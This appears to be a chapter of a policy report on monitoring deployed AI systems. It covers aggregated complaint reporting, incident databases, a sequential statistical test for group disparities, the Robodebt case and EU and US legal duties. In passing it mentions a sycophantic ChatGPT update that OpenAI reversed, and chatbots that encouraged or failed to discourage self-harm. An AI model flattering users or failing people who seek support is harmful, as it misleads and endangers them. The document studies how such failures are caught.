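Dai and colleagues define aggregated individual reporting as a process in which people affected by one particular system report their own experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate the system, and acts if the evaluation produces certain results.

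A complaints inbox at the benefits agency would have only the first part. To add the others, the agency would have to record whether the tool had flagged each complainant's claim, analyse the complaints together, and decide which findings would lead it to change something. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme that meets their definition is in mainstream use for AI. A hospital's study of its AI scribe came close, but the analysis was retrospective.

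What the administrator knows and can do depends on whether it is the developer, the deployer or an outsider.

| Administrator | What it knows beyond the reports | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | When it changed the system, and often how people use it | Change or withdraw the system | It can define the scope narrowly, ignore the findings or keep them private |
| Deployer | Its own case records | Change how staff use the system and press the developer for a fix | It may not be able to change the model, and the findings may embarrass it |
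| Outsider, such as a charity or regulator | Very little | Use publicity or legal pressure | It depends on others for data, and its funding may run out |

Outside projects can disappear even after a good start. UberCheats, a browser extension that Dai and colleagues describe as once widely praised, no longer exists. For the benefits tool, a mixed arrangement might work best. A charity could collect complaints, since claimants may prefer to complain to one, and the agency could give it monthly counts of claims and flags.

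People sometimes provide useful information about a system without meaning to report anything. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost as it happened. But the posts can't show how common such use was, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many people were using ChatGPT in these ways without posting about it.

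### Incident databases and flaw reports

AI incident databases also collect reports of harm, but they cover all AI systems and rely mostly on news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the two best known. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when they wrote. Contributors submit articles and human editors check them. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It uses language models to sort news stories, and it may count stories about the same event as separate events if they were published more than four days apart.

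A typical entry provides little information about how often a system fails. Dai and colleagues cite one about police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software despite a ban. It is evidence about the department's decision, but nobody could work out the software's error rate from it. Even sorting the entries is difficult. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

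The number of reported incidents can rise because a system has become more harmful, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for incidents in which chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that these entries covered two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that weren't about single events, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

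The researchers then made their own estimate from OpenAI's published rates and figures on chatbot use. Harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. The calculation is rough and assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Using their own model, the researchers found only a 59% probability that conversations had both increased and become safer on average.

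News-based databases are worst at recording slow, scattered harm to people journalists don't hear from. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. The benefits tool's 440 needless delays would probably go unrecorded for the same reasons.

Flaw disclosure instead aims to get a report of a particular fault to someone who can fix it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that could violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, only three let people report anonymously, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. The same flaw can affect many companies' models, but they found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors,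 so a researcher might have to fill in a separate form for each company.

Longpre and colleagues tried to solve this with FLARE-AI, a single form with six required questions that a reporter can send to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. They consulted 49 experts on the design but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, which protects reporters but leaves any aggregation to the recipients.

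Some flaws can be shown without combining reports. A caseworker who noticed that the tool flagged every scanned signature could demonstrate it with a few forms. But if the tool delayed one group of claimants three times as often as average, no single claim would reveal it.

### Vaccine reports and financial complaints

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four choices to make when setting up a system for reporting harmful events: which events to cover, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the results. Two American systems show that what the recipient does with the reports also matters.

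Two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration, jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients and members of the public may report any health problem after a vaccination, whether or not they think the vaccine caused it. Manufacturers and health professionals have to report some problems. Analysts look for side effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine.

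In 1999 the system received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants who had been given the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine was taken off the market. The physician Jake Scott describes this case in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, and stresses that nobody had to treat the 15 reports as confirmed injuries.

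The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives about a bank or lender to the company, which has to respond. This may well help the person who complained. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in the complaints, even though academics who analysed the complaints in aggregate found worrying trends. The system's designers had concentrated on resolving individual cases.

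VAERS has a serious weakness of its own because it doesn't record how many people received each vaccine. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a study in which hepatitis reports about children were more likely to be classed as serious than those about adults. Without the number of doses, the researchers couldn't tell whether any vaccine raised the risk of hepatitis.

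The number of reports also depends on how easy and rewarding it is to report. In October 2026 the US health department announced changes to how the government handles vaccine injuries (HHS, 2026). According to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026), the changes include payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Scott welcomes easier reporting but objects that the payments would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries increased. The benefits agency would face a milder version of this problem if it printed a link to its complaints form on every letter, because complaints would probably rise the next month even if the tool hadn't changed.

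### Comparing shares of reports and people

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for aggregated individual reports. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have reported. It doesn't require knowing what fraction of harmed people report, as long as that fraction doesn't differ too much between groups.

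Suppose one group makes up 10% of benefit claimants. If its members file 30% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of three. Let μ⁰ be the group's share of claimants and μ its long-run share of reports. The agency chooses a factor β for the over-representation it is willing to tolerate, and tests two hypotheses:

H₀: μ < βμ⁰

H₁: μ > βμ⁰

With β = 1.5, the agency raises an alarm only when it has strong evidence that the group files more than 15% of reports.

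To get from reports to harm, Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, which is the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person is harmed. It includes mistaken reports. The same ratio within the group is ρ_G. By Bayes' rule, the group's over-representation equals its members' probability of reporting divided by everyone's:

μ ÷ μ⁰ = P(report | group) ÷ P(report)

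Each probability of reporting equals the probability of harm multiplied by the matching ratio, so

μ ÷ μ⁰ = [P(harm | group) ÷ P(harm)] × (ρ_G ÷ ρ)

The part in square brackets is the relative risk, or how often the group suffers harm compared with the average. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and the group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, then the relative risk is at least β ÷ b.

In the researchers' example, β is 1.75 and no group's ratio is more than 25% above average, so b is 1.25. A group that the test flags must then suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. With the benefits agency's β of 1.5, the same assumption would give a relative risk of at least 1.2. If b could be as high as 1.5, the bound would fall to 1, and a flag would not be evidence of extra harm. The agency can't learn b from the reports, however many it receives.

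### When to raise an alarm

The simplest version of the test keeps a running count of reports from each group. After t reports in total, it flags a group whose count has reached

βμ⁰t + C√(2.07 × t × ln(k(2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

Here k is the number of groups, α is the acceptable probability of ever flagging any group wrongly, and C is 1/2. The first term is the count the group would reach at the highest tolerated share, and the second allows for chance variation.

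An ordinary test assumes that analysts choose a sample size in advance and check the result once, but an agency that checks after every report risks a false alarm each time. If it kept using a 5% threshold on a group right at the tolerated share, it would eventually flag the group by chance. The log₂ t term makes the allowance grow just fast enough to keep the total probability of a false alarm below α, no matter how long the agency continues.

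Suppose the agency monitors ten groups with α = 0.05. The table shows the threshold for a group that makes up 10% of claimants, and the counts the agency should expect if the group files 30% or 20% of reports.

| Total reports | Count needed for a flag | Expected count at 30% | Expected count at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 227 | 68.1 | **68.1** | 45.4 |
| 1,000 | 222.9 | 300.0 | 200.0 |
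| 2,162 | 432.4 | 648.6 | **432.4** |

The expected count reaches the threshold after about 230 reports in the first case and about 2,160 in the second. Actual counts would fluctuate, so the flag could come somewhat earlier or later. The second case takes more than nine times as many reports because 20% is only five points above the tolerated 15%, whereas 30% is 15 points above.

These are large numbers for one city. If all 440 claimants who were needlessly delayed in a year filed a report, the agency would need about six months to collect 230 reports and nearly five years to collect 2,160. If only a quarter of them did, it would need about two years for 230 and 20 years for 2,160, and it would surely have replaced the tool before the 20 years were up.

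The wait grows much more slowly than the number of groups tested. If the agency tested ten independent groups at 5% each, the probability of at least one false alarm could reach 40%. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of groups, so each of the ten groups would be tested at 0.5%. In the 30% case, the expected count would reach the threshold after 173 reports with one group, 227 with ten and 282 with a hundred.

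Small groups take many more reports to flag. A group that made up 1% of claimants and filed 3% of reports would also be over-represented by a factor of three, but this version of the test would need about 25,100 reports to flag it. One reason is that C = 1/2 allows for the largest possible variation in a yes-or-no outcome, which is far too cautious for a rare one. A smaller C speeds up the test but makes the guarantee against false alarms only approximate, and the agency should wait for a minimum number of reports before it flags any group.

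Dai and colleagues also propose a version based on betting. The test starts with one imaginary dollar for each group and bets that each new report will come from that group. It sets the odds so that the money isn't expected to grow unless the group's share of reports exceeds βμ⁰. With ten groups and α = 0.05, the test flags a group when its dollar has grown to $200, which is unlikely to happen by luck with these odds.

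With the best possible bets, this would take roughly 75 reports in the 30% case, 590 in the 20% case and 900 for the group that makes up 1% of claimants. In practice it would take more, because the size of each bet has to be estimated from the reports received so far.

### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers already knew that young men had the highest risk, and Dai and colleagues wanted to find out how soon the reports could have shown this.

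The team divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex, and set α to 0.1. They set β to 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. If that is right, a group with more than twice its share of reports must include some real cases.

The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which VAERS had received by 23 March 2021. The version with C = 1/2 needed 69 reports, which took five days longer. The betting test flagged males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Regulators extended the vaccine to 12- to 15-year-olds only around then, so the later date isn't surprising.

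The order of the reports made some difference. When the team shuffled them 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the trials, and the version with C = 1/2 did so in about 20. A bigger limitation is that the researchers knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to pick it out from everything else in VAERS, although doctors had begun to publish case studies.

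The second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities. The data covered about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Dai and colleagues defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. A lender might have other good reasons to refuse such an applicant, so a high rate of such refusals suggests discrimination but doesn't prove it.

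Nobody had filed reports, so the team simulated three patterns of reporting by people whose applications had failed. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orders.

| Who reports | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | Relative risk of the flagged group | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | Relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
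| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a clearly higher risk in every case, even when most reports came from people who hadn't suffered the harm. This was better than the bound guaranteed. In the last pattern, some groups' report-to-incidence ratio was up to 2.7 times the average, so a flag at β = 1.8 didn't guarantee any extra risk.

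A faster version with a smaller C did worse under that pattern. At β = 1.6 it needed only 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. An agency that acted on such a flag could spend months investigating a group that was hardly worse off than anyone else.

Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and repeating the test on the same data with higher values, which is statistically valid. The agency would get an early warning, then a better idea of the severity.

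### What can make the result misleading

Unequal reporting rates are the most obvious danger. The table below shows three ways 440 needless delays might lead to reports, for a group that makes up 10% of claimants.

| Situation | Delayed in the group | Of whom report | Delayed outside the group | Of whom report | Group's share of reports | Group's relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports at the same rate | 132 | 33 | 308 | 77 | 30% | 3 |
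| The group reports more readily | 44 | 33 | 396 | 99 | 25% | 1 |
| The group rarely reports | 132 | 11 | 308 | 77 | 12.5% | 3 |

In the second situation, an advice centre might be helping members of the group to complain. With enough reports, the test would flag the group although its members suffer no more delays than anyone else, and the agency would investigate unnecessarily. In the third, members might be afraid to criticise the agency. The test would then miss a group with three times the average risk of delay, and its members would be left waiting for their money. This mistake is probably more common among people with the most to lose.

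The agency could check for both because it knows whose payments were late. It could compare the reporting rates of claimants paid late in each group, then use those rates to interpret reports about things it can't see, such as missed rent. It wouldn't need reports to measure the delays themselves. An outside charity doesn't have these records, so it depends much more on assumptions about who reports.

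Coordinated reports can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the agency has 150 reports, of which 15 come from the group, and a social media campaign persuades 60 more members to complain in one week. The group then accounts for 75 of 210 reports, which exceeds the threshold of about 64 at that point. The test assumes that reports are independent, but the same campaign prompted these 60. Asking for a claim number would keep out duplicates and people who never made a claim, but not genuine claimants who joined the campaign. Those claimants shouldn't be excluded, because some may have real complaints that they hadn't known where to send.

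The test also needs each group's share of the population. Even in the vaccine study, the government data broke down vaccinations by age and by sex, but not by both together. Dai and colleagues estimated the share of young men by multiplying the two figures, which is accurate only if men and women of each age were equally likely to get vaccinated. Errors in these shares can change the result. If a group that files 20% of reports makes up 15% of claimants rather than 10%, it is over-represented by a factor of only 1.33, and the agency would be wrong to flag it at β = 1.5.

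Statistical analysis of reports can't detect harm that nobody notices. A claimant who doesn't know she was underpaid won't report it. If a whole group is in this position, its share of reports will look reassuringly low. The agency would find these people only by checking a random sample of payments.

Finally, the test detects groups that fare worse than average, so it can miss a tool that is bad for everyone. If the 440 needless delays were spread evenly and everyone was equally likely to complain, each group would file its expected share of reports and there would be no disparity for the test to detect. To find the problem, the agency would have to compare the total with the 210 needless delays in the year before it had the tool.

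## Who must act on the evidence

The rise in the benefits agency's needless delays, from 210 one year to 440 the next, is good evidence that the tool is failing. That evidence helps claimants only if someone with the power to change or stop the tool acts on it.

### Knowledge and power along the supply chain

In the benefits example, the people who suffer most from a fault have the least power to correct it.

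| Party | What it sees | What it can change | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results and often the logs | The model, for every customer | Sales, if customers find out |
| Deployer | The setting, its staff and the payment records | How staff use the tool, and whether they use it at all | Money and reputation |
| User | Single errors, one claim at a time | Their own decision on that claim | Time |
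| Affected person | The delay and what it led to | Very little, beyond complaining or appealing | Money for rent |

The division of responsibility is more complicated when several companies supply one product. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes several arrangements. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models, hosts them and runs the application. This helps explain how it could reverse its sycophantic update within days. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives its learners' data and the model's host also processes it, but customers often expect a host to do nothing else with their data. Mistral developed Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosts for other companies to build on. If one of those companies' products gave bad advice, the company might not know whether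 its own instructions or Mistral's model was at fault.

Vadlamani and colleagues note that a developer's own teams can examine the training data and the model, while regulators may see all or only part of them. Users and outside researchers can usually only try inputs and look at the outputs.

More access doesn't always settle a dispute. ProPublica journalists argued that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US justice system, was biased because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. Its developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk for each group. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness. A benefits agency that chooses its definition of fairness before the results arrive can avoid having this argument while claimants wait for money.

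### Connecting use, incidents and impacts

Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead in monitoring, because companies have little incentive to share what they know and charities and academics have limited access. They describe three kinds of information. Hosts know which products and industries use a model. Application developers know what people do with a product. Incidents and wider effects are often easier to observe from outside the companies. Governments should connect all three and link the results to specific remedies.

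Suppose 12 cities use the benefits tool, and a national regulator receives 90 complaints about version 1 and 120 about version 2. The developer's figures show that complaints fell from 6% of version 1's 1,500 flags to 3% of version 2's 4,000, so the higher count doesn't show that version 2 is worse. The cities' payment records could show whether needless delays had fallen too, or whether claimants had just given up complaining.

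The first of the paper's four recommendations is to set up incident reporting that links each harm to the use of an AI system. Governments could start cheaply by monitoring public sources, and later create an ombudsman to take citizens' reports or require companies to report major incidents.

The second is to establish ways to collect data. Voluntary requests are flexible, but the companies most willing to answer may not be typical. Governments could also fund independent researchers or compel companies to answer, as Britain's statistics office can under the Digital Economy Act 2017.

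The third is to request a first set of figures and hire people to analyse them. Suggested figures include use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, hours of downtime, and the number of accounts closed for misuse. The fourth is to support technical methods that make AI use easier to see, such as watermarks and identifiers for AI agents.

Most of the suggested figures measure use or harm. A regulator could learn from them that many employers screen CVs with the same model, but not whether those employers hire better people. Stein and colleagues propose adding economic data and surveys of affected people, which come closer to showing whether a system does what it is meant to do.

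Stein and colleagues support their proposals with mixed evidence from other industries. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Nobody has yet shown which approach works best for AI, and Stein and colleagues call for research on this.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can have the evidence it needs to act and still keep a system running. The scheme applied a simple automated rule and involved no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its findings in July 2023.

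From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide other evidence, the department divided the annual figure evenly across the year. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The department would therefore claim that it had overpaid her, and she would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

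Officials had several warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. Many people complained publicly from late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. The Royal Commission found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. He and others later made similar rulings. The department accepted its losses in these cases but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, so other people with debts couldn't cite them. If the department had appealed, it would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme.

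The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling and days before the Federal Court declared one of the debts unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Each successful appeal corrected one debt but didn't change how debts were calculated. The Royal Commission recommended that departments tell senior staff about important tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's first-level decisions be public. These changes would help more when officials don't know about a fault than when they know and would rather continue, so outsiders also need to see the evidence.

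Robodebt also had a badly chosen measure of success. The government expected the scheme to save money, so a large number of debts looked like a good result. The *Monitor* section of Australia's current technical standard for government AI says monitoring should identify outputs that "misalign with its intended purpose". Robodebt could have passed that check if its purpose was to raise debts, but would have failed if its purpose was to recover money that people owed.

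### A response procedure

Robodebt's officials did not have to act on warnings, however many they received. The benefits agency can avoid this by setting out, before launch, which result will require a response, who will decide how to respond and by when.

Suppose the agency launches the tool on 1 January with a limit of 210 needless delays a year, or about 52 a quarter. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, chance would push the count to 70 or more in only about 1% of quarters, so 70 is a reasonable trigger. At the rate of 440 a year, the first quarter would produce about 110. A review takes about six weeks, so the last results for that quarter would arrive around 12 May, and a 14-day deadline would require the agency to decide by 26 May. If it then returned to its old process and delays fell to their old rate, about 140 fewer people would be needlessly delayed during the rest of the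 year.

Someone has to be responsible for deciding how to act on the evidence. Stein and Dunlop recommend giving this role to a senior member of staff with a support team. The privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. They should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person may decide, what triggers intervention, where a problem goes next, and what happened last time. In the benefits agency, this person needs the authority to switch off the tool and should preferably not be the one who bought it.

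Outsiders can check whether the owner does the job. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a table that sets out each party's responsibilities, from the first idea for a system through to monitoring. Assessors then interview the parties to check whether each met its responsibilities. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method identifies real problems, but have not yet tested whether organisations would then fix them.

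The response should depend on what the owner finds.

| Finding | Response | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The count has reached 70 and nobody knows why | Warn caseworkers, and have a second person check each flag before delaying a payment | The agency |
| Most needless reviews are about missing signatures | Tell caseworkers to ignore those flags | The agency |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | Suspend the tool and retrain it to predict wrong payments | The developer, with the agency's records |
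| The retrained tool still exceeds the limit | Withdraw the tool | The agency |

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people have to correct live systems quickly, which rules out full retraining as an immediate fix. The agency should therefore be able to take the first two steps without waiting for the developer. It could also have the tool switch off automatically if the owner misses the deadline, so that a delay inside the agency doesn't prolong the delays for claimants.

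Finally, the agency should reply to everyone who complained. The reply could say that most needless reviews were about signatures, that the agency will no longer hold up payments for this reason, and when it will publish the next count. The agency can also write to people whose payments were delayed but who never complained, because its records identify them.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of these steps. Its monitoring rules mainly concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says these include some systems used to give access to essential public services, so the benefits tool would probably count as high-risk.

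The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the developer to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This comes close to requiring evidence that the system does what it is meant to do, because the Act's definition of performance refers to the intended purpose. But the developer writes that purpose, so it could report that 80% of reviews found a fault and leave out payments. The data "may be provided by deployers", so the developer might never see the payment records.

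Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they have between two and 15 days, depending on the incident. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the text in RGPD's *Reporting of serious incidents*. A deadline for the authority is unusual and useful. But 440 needless delays probably wouldn't count as a serious incident unless, for example, the tool discriminated unlawfully. The Commission was due to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but published a draft eight weeks late (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

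The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention wrong payments, the agency could comply without counting them. If the agency has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authority. It must also tell claimants that it uses the tool on them, which would help them know what to complain about. It must keep logs for at least six months, which is too short to compare one year with the next, although the Act requires a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it.

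Articles 85 and 86 of the Act give rights to individuals. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the authority. The text in RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* requires the authority to take complaints "into account", but doesn't set a deadline or require a reply. The right to complain also doesn't cover a tool that is useless but complies with the Act.

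Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A claimant could use this right to learn that a missing signature had led to a flag, but the agency might answer that a flag isn't a decision, since she got her money in the end. The consumer group BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), recommends linking this right to the right to complain. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already provides an equivalent right.

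### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deployer duties in Article 26 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't change the start date of Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

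Articles 72, 73 and 86 probably have little effect yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duties before then. Article 85 is more useful now, because people can complain about breaches of rules that already apply, such as the ban on social scoring.

If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This gives developers a reason to delay redesigns, since one that redesigned the benefits tool to predict wrong payments might have to comply years earlier than one that left it alone.

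The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the delay arose because the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards was out by October 2026.

### US rules and the NIST framework

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight, a way to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless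 it has a waiver.

The memorandum requires an agency's impact assessment to state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, and to support them with metrics or qualitative analysis. The monitoring rules focus on performance, security and harmful effects, so an agency might never check whether the system delivered the expected benefit. The memorandum doesn't cover city agencies, and it covers companies only through federal contracts.

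The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same reporting rules to AI medical devices as to ordinary ones. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and five working days in some urgent cases. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction, which includes a failure to "perform as intended", if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

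These rules are better at catching devices that break than devices that don't help. If a sepsis model misses a patient, doctors may see only that the patient got worse. If it produces hundreds of useless alerts, no single alert is a reportable injury. The FDA considers effectiveness before it allows a device on the market, though most AI devices are cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one. Some software that supports doctors' decisions isn't legally a device. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use, which suggests that it had not settled on a method.

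NIST's AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to covering the full feedback loop, since it also calls for checking whether a system achieves its intended purposes. Under MEASURE 3.3, organisations should set up reporting and appeal channels and include the feedback in their evaluation metrics. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers user input, appeals, incident response and decommissioning. But the framework is voluntary, so a benefits agency does not have to follow it.

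| Rule | Who has the duty | Position in December 2026 | Does it require evidence of intended function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 | Developer | Applies, but the high-risk category doesn't yet | Partly, for the purpose the developer states |
| EU Article 73 | Developer and authority | Same as Article 72 | No, only reports of serious harm or breaches |
| EU Article 26 | Deployer | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | No, unless the instructions call for it |
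| EU Article 85 | Authority | Applies | No, it concerns breaches of the Act |
| EU Article 86 | Deployer | Same as Article 72 | No, it explains single decisions |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Deadline passed in April 2026 | Partly, as a benefit the agency expects |
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Applies | Only where a failure could cause serious harm |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Voluntary | Yes, for those who follow it |

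### The case against heavier duties

Critics think the EU rules are already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed the problem. The EU conceded in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than it had expected, partly because the standards were late. A small developer could spend a lot on documents that don't help anyone.

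This is a good argument against long lists of requirements, but a weaker one against measuring outcomes. The benefits agency could count needless delays every month from the payment records it already has. If a quarter of the 440 delayed claimants complained and each complaint took 20 minutes to read, the agency would spend about 37 hours a year reading them. Failing to check can cost much more, as it did with the DWP's housing benefit algorithm.

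Privacy is a more serious concern, especially for chatbots, where the records include what people typed. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting chat logs only with consent, and admit that people who know they are sharing their chats may not be typical. Totals are safer and often sufficient. Testing for bias is harder because an agency may need to know claimants' ethnicity to check whether it treats them equally. The Omnibus now lets deployers as well as developers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

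Companies may also be less candid if their reports can be used against them. Stein and colleagues note that a duty to publish misuse figures could lead a company to look less hard for misuse. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm actlegal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose model isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That helps only a little, since a claimant's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

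Stein and colleagues warn that if governments promise complete confidentiality, commercial interests can come into conflict with public safety. A better compromise might be to keep reports of near-misses confidential, so that others can learn from them, and to publish totals of actual harm. Developers would then have less to fear from reporting a fault early, and claimants could still see whether the tool was making them wait.

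The last objection, that nobody will read the reports, has some force because analysing them takes staff time that a regulator may not have. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request one figure at a time, analyse it, and judge whether it was useful before asking for more. A regulator could go further and ask only for figures that would change what it does. For the benefits tool, it could begin with the numbers of wrong payments found and needless delays, each compared with the year before the tool came into use.
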